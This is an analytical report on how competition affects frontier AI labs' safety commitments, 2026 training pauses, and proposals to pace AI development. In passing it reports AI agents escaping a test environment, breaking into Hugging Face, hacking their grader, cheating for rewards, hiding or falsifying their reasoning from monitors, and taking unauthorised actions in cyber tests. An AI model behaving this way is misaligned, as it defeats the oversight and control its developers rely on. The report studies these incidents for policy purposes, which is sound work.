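An appendix to the new policy is directly relevant to the claim that a lead lets a lab be more cautious. It covers models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams in sensitive fields. If Anthropic had such a model, or was about to, and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development and release as needed until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk. This promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic would also delay if all its competitors had strong safeguards and its own were weaker.

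This supports Aschenbrenner's idea that a developer could use part of a lead for safety work. But the lead must be over every competitor. If OpenAI were about to build a similar model, Anthropic would not have to delay, even if the best Chinese lab were two years behind. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the appendix.

### Shorter tests

The Decoder reported that OpenAI shortened its safety reviews considerably after releasing GPT-4 in 2023. This would reduce safety work more directly than changing a promise would. Competition is a plausible cause, because a lab that tests for months may launch after its competitors.

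Automation is another plausible cause of shorter test periods. OpenAI's framework requires automated tests of every model it covers, and reserves slower expert investigations for cases where its safety advisers want more evidence. Labs also release models more often than they did in 2023, so each release may need less testing if it differs little from the last. A shorter test period is therefore weak evidence that safety work has suffered, unless it is clear which tests the lab left out. However, automated tests are least likely to find dangers that nobody has thought to measure.

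Anthropic made similar changes without mentioning competition. In October 2024 it doubled the longest interval between comprehensive tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In May 2025, the month it activated a stricter safeguards standard, it dropped protection against sophisticated insiders from that standard's security requirements, explaining that such attackers were not important to the dangers the standard was meant to prevent. This made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it, but that alone does not show that competition was the reason.

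Rapid development can weaken testing even if a lab skips no tests. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial of whether its models help people do dangerous biology. It found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the results are ready. Safety researchers then have good evidence only about older models.

### Employees who fear the strongest models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November 2026, reported that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safe to release. Its sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some staff thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

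The sources blamed two technical problems. First, labs improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when one of the many approaches it tries succeeds, and more capable models get better at earning those rewards by cheating. Second, the most advanced models show less of their reasoning, or write a misleading version of it, so monitors that read the reasoning miss more.

Employees told Axios they feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more time for security.

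The story is good evidence of alarm among staff, but it does not identify a safety step that either lab skipped for competitive reasons. The best alternative explanation is that nobody knows how to control these models. A lab without competitors would then have the same problem, but more time to work on it. Both labs have also kept such models from the public, which is a sign of restraint unless they are using them internally with too little protection. During a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

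Marks, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, pointed to competition more directly. Fortune (2026) reported Marks as saying that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks was in a position to know what colleagues thought, but this is testimony about motives rather than a record of a decision.

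### Measurements of safety effort

Labs publish little about how many people work on safety, how much they spend on it or how long they test each model. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic commit to a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, which would at least give outsiders a figure to track. News about individual teams is a poor substitute for such figures. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) mentioned in February that OpenAI had dismantled its mission alignment team, which was supposed to help ensure that very advanced AI benefits everyone. A reorganisation like that can reduce safety work or just move it elsewhere in the company.

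OpenAI is the source of one of the few published figures on how much computing power safety work takes. After the Hugging Face break-in, it began using software that checks a model's internal activity at every token and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that this monitoring needs about 20 percent more computing power. Constantin describes this as a fifth of the total, but it is a sixth if the 20 percent is added to what training needs. OpenAI requires the monitoring for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, so the figure does not show how much computing power it devotes to safety as a whole.

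An independent rating reported by Axios gave Anthropic and OpenAI As and Bs for information sharing, risk assessment and governance. They and Google DeepMind were far ahead of xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the gap was growing. xAI and Meta had not shown that they invested more than minimally in safety research.

A narrower 2026 rating by Guidelight AI Standards assessed whether five labs had published plans for containing a model that escapes. OpenAI did best, with three points out of five, and Anthropic and Meta did worst, ZURB reported. OpenAI earned most of its points for pausing some work.

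Such ratings are better at measuring what labs disclose than how careful they are. A lawyer told TechCrunch that a company could face a claim of deceptive marketing if it breaks a very specific safety promise. Fear of lawsuits could therefore make a lab's plans vague even without competition. If ratings start to affect what labs are allowed to sell, labs may also learn to do well on them without becoming safer. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, told Axios that labs might try to "game" any benchmarks that regulators use.

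### Safety practice in Chinese labs

Anthropic's paper *2028* reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published safety evaluations as of 2025, and that none had published tests of whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the rating that Axios reported, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba failed because they had not published a safety framework.

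A count of published results excludes any tests the labs ran privately. CAISI's finding that a DeepSeek model obeyed most malicious requests is better evidence of weak safeguards because the agency tested the model directly. Together, these findings make it likely that Chinese labs take fewer precautions than the leading American ones. Anthropic notes that more researchers in China are becoming concerned about AI risks, but says this concern has not yet changed the labs' practices enough to match those of American labs.

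It is harder to show that competition with the United States is the cause. None of these measurements cover an earlier period when Chinese labs faced less pressure, so they cannot show a decline. Meta and xAI also received poor marks, although they are American and have access to the best chips. This pattern fits the race models' prediction that followers take more risks. But OpenAI and Anthropic both began with safety as part of their stated purpose, which could explain their higher marks just as well.

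### The "race to the top"

Anthropic's leaders argue that competition can also improve safety, an effect they call a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how this is supposed to work. A lab adopts a responsible practice and publishes the methods. Some engineers choose to work there because of the practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar influence.

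The best example is the spread of safety frameworks. Within months of Anthropic's first framework, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and the total number of companies other than Anthropic with such policies has since reached 11. Some labs also introduced filters for questions about biological weapons that resemble Anthropic's. Governments borrowed the idea of safety frameworks too, and California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish them.

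Labs may have followed the same outside advice, and more recently the same laws, instead of, or as well as, imitating each other. In its governance framework, OpenAI credits the independent evaluator METR with first proposing responsible scaling policies, and also mentions safety laws.

A newer example has the same difficulty. In fall 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, but it had also signed the White House accord, which called for outside assessment, and had recently lost control of a model during a test.

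Amodei admits that commercial pressure toward a "race to the bottom" is "very real", and that a lab trying to lead by example also speeds up the field. Imitation can also weaken standards. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to drop their own promises without adding the new reports that came with it. Cheap practices that attract staff or satisfy regulators probably spread most easily. Copying a long pause costs a company much more, and the losses start immediately.

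### Pauses and delays in 2026

Labs did slow down several times in 2026, which is the best evidence against the idea that competition always overrides caution.

| Lab | When disclosed | What it paused or delayed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Early August | Work on its Astra model, with a possible delay to release | Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities |
| OpenAI | August 18 | About two weeks of reinforcement learning before deployment; the largest planned runs stayed on hold | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's abilities |
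| Anthropic | Early September | Some advanced training | Concern about agents attacking outside systems |
| OpenAI | Late November | Training and evaluation of its most capable model in September | A series of security incidents, according to TechCrunch |
| Anthropic | November | First stage of training for a new model, by six weeks | More time for security; no incident caused the delay |

The pauses had drawbacks for the labs. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" in making its training more secure. The company later said its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch story.

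Accidents seem to have caused most of this caution. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes a source saying the Hugging Face break-in had changed how labs thought about building larger models safely. Britain's AISI had also recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake identities and put malicious code into a public software project.

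OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, which was a serious gap in its safety work. The company's explanation was that it had underestimated what the model could do. A less hurried lab might have been more careful, but no public evidence shows this.

One lab's pause did not immediately lead its competitor to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. By September 2, Anthropic had disclosed that it had paused some training (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). The timing is consistent with Anthropic imitating its competitor, but both companies were also responding to similar accidents.

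The pauses were also short, and customers kept pressing for fewer restrictions. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks and needed stronger safeguards. The company still planned to release it broadly soon, but would at first limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic was meanwhile updating its models to address complaints about cost and excessive refusals. Both companies were preparing to go public. Fixing unnecessary refusals need not make a model less safe, but the updates show how directly customers can press a lab to loosen its filters.

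### Safety gains from government involvement

The national-security framing has probably helped one kind of safety work, security against theft, because it gave the White House a reason to offer labs warnings about threats and help with vetting staff. The White House made this offer in June 2026, months after Anthropic had changed its promise of stronger security to a recommendation.

Agencies can also help with tests that a private company cannot do alone. OpenAI notes that much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so it must work with the government to fully study whether a model would help someone build one. Research on whether a model shares its developers' goals benefits less from this kind of help, because officials have no classified knowledge of how to make a model trustworthy.

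### How much the contest with China explains

Commercial competition is better documented than the contest with China as a cause of weaker safety commitments. Anthropic's new policy and OpenAI's clause both refer to other developers in general, and the leading American labs usually compete most closely with each other.

Events in 2026 also suggest that pressure from China did not prevent caution. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July brought Chinese labs closer to the frontier, yet OpenAI paused work on Astra weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release. OpenAI might still have paused for longer if China had been further behind.

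The national-security framing has had a clearer indirect effect. Anthropic listed "an anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons for rewriting its policy, and complained that Washington now prioritised competitiveness and economic growth over AI safety. A law binding every American lab would have removed much of the problem of pausing alone. Officials often cited China when they opposed such laws, so the framing probably contributed to Anthropic dropping its promise. But general dislike of regulation and the labs' own lobbying for lighter rules could have produced the same result.

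Fear of China also limits what some lab leaders are willing to consider. Amodei rejects stopping AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", though he also thinks AI will bring great benefits and people can build it safely. Anthropic has warned that companies and governments will have to make hard safety decisions under "competitive and geopolitical pressures", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. These statements are evidence that the contest with China makes a complete halt less likely, but much weaker evidence that it has led a lab to skip a particular test.

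Direct government pressure on labs has sometimes favored fewer restrictions and sometimes more. The clearest case of officials asking for fewer is the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic remove two limits on military use, which the company refused. The White House and the Commerce Department, meanwhile, delayed several releases for security reasons. None of these cases shows an American lab cutting its own safety testing because an agency told it to beat China.

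## Proposals to slow AI development without giving up the lead

In May 2026 Anthropic wanted the US government to help American labs get 12 to 24 months ahead of China. On September 12 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the same labs to slow down. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed his call within hours, according to Parekh. Three days before Amodei's call, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI had already been asking for restraint.

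These leaders support pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. This is less of a reversal than it seems, because Anthropic had always presented a lead partly as a way to gain time for caution, and Amodei now thinks the labs need that time.

### Why Amodei wants to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing AI development. One is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because labs use it to build the next generation of models. He thinks that if this continues unchecked, AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it.

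The other is the break-in at Hugging Face. During a test that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped their closed environment and, without being told to, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack the "grader" evaluating their performance, and according to Amodei, some sacrificed themselves so that the group would succeed. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training and moved resources to safety.

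Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He doesn't show how he arrived at this forecast. He also points out that several labs, including Anthropic, have had similar but milder incidents, which makes it hard to blame one careless company.

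Amodei thought a 2023 campaign for a pause made little sense. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have learned little from them about those dangers. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, and people can study them. He believes a delay of a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if labs spent it on safety research. Without that research, a delay would achieve little, as in Gan's model of three racing labs.

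### Amodei's three steps

1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as an employee. The evaluators check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Frontier labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

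The steps need not happen in this order. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei wants governments to require them at other labs. The White House accord does not include that requirement. Evaluators do not slow development by themselves, but they would let a competitor check whether a lab was keeping a promise to go slowly.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

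On November 30 Amodei published a sequel that turned the plan into an outline for legislation. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Government or licensed private testers could block a company from releasing a model or even training it internally. Labs could not exceed certain capability levels without matching gains in safety and security.

The newest element is a waiting period before a lab can use a significantly better model to help build the next one. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, during which its staff may use the new model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable.

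A 14-day wait would do little to slow AI development now. If a new generation of models takes six months to develop, the wait adds at most 8 percent to that time, and probably less, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. But if recursive self-improvement cut development to two weeks, the same wait could double it.

The mathematician Olle Häggström still considers Anthropic's experiment with 14-day waits hopelessly weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations would reach extremely powerful AI, in which case 14-day waits would add 84 days in total. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra time Amodei says he wants. Amodei's own argument therefore supports the longer waits, and 14 days is a small fraction of them.

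Anthropic has also made larger sacrifices. It has delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and begun moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors do not seem to have expected much harm to the business.

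### OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people because of the danger of losing control. Labs would agree on a series of limits and pass each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew.

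Altman and Brockman want common rules so that careful labs are not left behind. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal has no initial limit, no one to check compliance and no penalty for breaking the rules. Two months earlier, Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman thought slowing down would have drawbacks but would be worth it to keep the public's confidence.

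They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier. Perplexity shows how uncertain a model is, after pretraining (the first stage of training), about the next token in a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity instead and call it pretraining loss.

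Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures even though competitors can use them to see how far along the company is. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus thought perplexity was a much better basis for limits than the amount of compute, because labs keep learning to get more out of the same chips (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's figures in return, but said that limits based on loss had three drawbacks. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the details:

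- Loss misses what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on a general index of ability and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
- A lab could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Evading the limit would cost it almost nothing.
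- Labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people want. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training exercises of this kind contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The two companies' positions are closer than this list suggests. Pachocki had proposed using loss together with other measurements, and Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Kaplan makes a strong case against relying on perplexity alone, but nobody at OpenAI had quite suggested doing that.

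### What slowing down would do to the lead

Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give labs time to work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Whether the United States would keep its lead depends on what China does. The table shows the lead after a year, assuming that American labs start six months ahead and that labs in both countries normally make one month's progress every month.

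| Policy for one year | American progress | Chinese progress | Lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 12 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| The United States halves its speed | 6 months | 12 months | None |
| The United States halves its speed, and chip controls slow China by a quarter | 6 months | 9 months | 3 months |
| Both halve their speed | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |

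At half speed, a three-month lead would last six months, and the 24-month lead Anthropic hoped for in May would last four years. This is why Amodei combines pacing with strict export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which would tighten those controls. His answer to people who worry about China is that the United States has other ways to hold it back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

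That is a good answer for short delays, but a poor one for the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a real difference. Stopping all American progress for six weeks would use up a little under a quarter of a six-month lead, and Anthropic is postponing only one stage of one model. But Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If they alone took an extra year, they would use up a 12-month lead or turn a six-month lead into a six-month deficit.

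The table is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because slower American progress would also give Chinese labs less to copy, though nobody knows how large this effect is.

### The incident hotline and the 2026 summits

Amodei's plan therefore needs either a much longer lead or China's cooperation, and the two governments have only begun to talk. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

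The two governments used different names for the subject of their talks. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the White House said the leaders had agreed on that term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

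A hotline could help in a case like the one at Hugging Face. If an American lab's agents escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. But officials can only warn of incidents they know about, and OpenAI was not monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said who would staff the hotline or what would happen after an alert.

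Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the talks would also cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The talks involved no commitment to slow development. When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, BigGo Finance (2026) reported. Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Both agreements are welcome, but neither affects how fast a lab can train its next model.

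Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in Shenzhen he opposed any global regulation that might constrain AI. Xi called for the United States and China to work together on AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's position also suits China because it is behind, and common rules would restrain the leader most.

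### Whether chip controls make an agreement harder

Supporters of chip controls think the controls make a US-China agreement to slow AI development more likely, because China has more reason to bargain if it cannot catch up. Opponents argue that the controls convince Beijing that Washington wants to hold China down, so Beijing would see an American offer to slow down together as another attempt to do that.

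Beijing would have some grounds for this suspicion. In the table, the American lead stays at six months when both countries halve their speed, so China would be promising to remain second. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls during any negotiations, so American diplomats couldn't offer the concession that China would probably value most. They could still offer a lower risk of disaster, but this would appeal to Beijing only if it took that risk seriously.

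In November, the new American rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi still proposed cooperation on AI safety, and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported an agreement to draw up an action plan for stable relations. Tighter controls did not prevent modest cooperation in this case. But a limit on training would be a much greater sacrifice for China than the promises made in Shenzhen, which required very little of it.

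*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips among the main unresolved disputes and quotes Xi as saying that the two countries must "manage differences". In *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts told CNA that the new restrictions would test the truce. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures in the dispute over distillation.

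The Cold War suggests that a country can restrict its rival's access to technology and still reach agreements with it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed nuclear arms treaties in the 1970s while Western countries continued to restrict exports of advanced computers. But the two countries had roughly equal nuclear forces, so neither was agreeing to stay behind, and each could count the other's missile silos by satellite.

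### Competition law

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and an agreement among labs to build weaker models for a while could look like such a restriction. A safety rationale is not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that price competition would endanger the public. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

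There are several ways to avoid the antitrust problem. A law that set the same limits for every lab would remove the need for a private agreement. The Defense Production Act also lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies and protects participants from antitrust claims, though officials would have to argue that slower AI helps national defence. Each lab could instead adopt the same published limit on its own, which is how Kaplan understands Pachocki's proposal. This is legally safer, but a lab could drop the limit whenever it liked because it would have promised its competitors nothing.

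### Verification

Inside the United States, embedded evaluators could check most of what a lab promises, but some promises are vague. For example, Anthropic's staff may use a new model for safety research during the 14-day wait, but research into why a model fails often also helps improve it. An evaluator would have to judge which purpose an experiment served.

Checking on China would be much harder, since satellites reveal little about what chips are doing and each lab measures its own perplexity. Inspectors with an employee's access could settle many doubts, but they would also learn the methods that make a lab's models good, and each government would suspect the other's inspectors of spying. The Toda Peace Institute, a research group, suggests borrowing from arms control, whose negotiators have spent decades designing checks for governments that do not trust each other. The institute would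 give a body with wider membership than a coalition of democracies the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems.

### The temptation to cheat

Recursive self-improvement makes an agreement more valuable but harder to keep. If AI made research ten times as fast, a lab that secretly broke a speed limit for one month would make as much progress as it now makes in ten. Labs that kept to the agreement could fall far behind before anyone noticed the violation, which is the danger of hidden progress in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

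Frequent, small checks would help more than a broad promise, because they shorten the time in which a country can benefit from cheating. Starting with limits that slow development only slightly would also help. A country that loses a week by honouring an agreement its rival has broken can recover, and it has learned that the rival may not keep its commitments.

### Critics of the labs' plans

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), David Karpf, who studies technology and politics, objects that companies should not design their own regulation. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but notes that each proposal would benefit Anthropic and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing. He thinks bank supervision works because the law requires it and the government can impose heavy fines. He expects that evaluators who work in a lab's offices by invitation, for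 a fraction of its staff's pay, would eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

Amodei's November outline answers part of the objection Karpf raised in September. It would make evaluators compulsory, let testers block a model, allow states to pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for the harm they cause. But Congress has not passed any of these measures, so evaluators still work at Anthropic on terms that Anthropic sets, and Karpf's warning about their independence applies in full.

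Other critics think fear of China undermines the plan. Amodei's willingness to go slowly depends on staying ahead of authoritarian states, so it would disappear in a close race, when caution is most necessary. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* rejects the idea that whoever reaches human-level AI first wins. If that is right, the United States could safely lose a few months, and pacing would not have to wait for a long lead or a treaty. This criticism is persuasive about small leads today, but less so if recursive self-improvement makes a few months matter much more.

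The remaining opponents oppose any slowdown. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed with the September essay, and Washington dismissed the plan as a hoax, according to Parekh. Huang sells the chips that faster development requires, but there is also a serious argument against delay that does not depend on commercial interests. Amodei made part of it when he wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI can speed up medicine as much as he expects, a delay of a year or two would lead to many deaths. Whether it would prevent more deaths than it caused depends on how likely a disaster is and how much safety researchers could achieve in that time, and Amodei does not estimate either.
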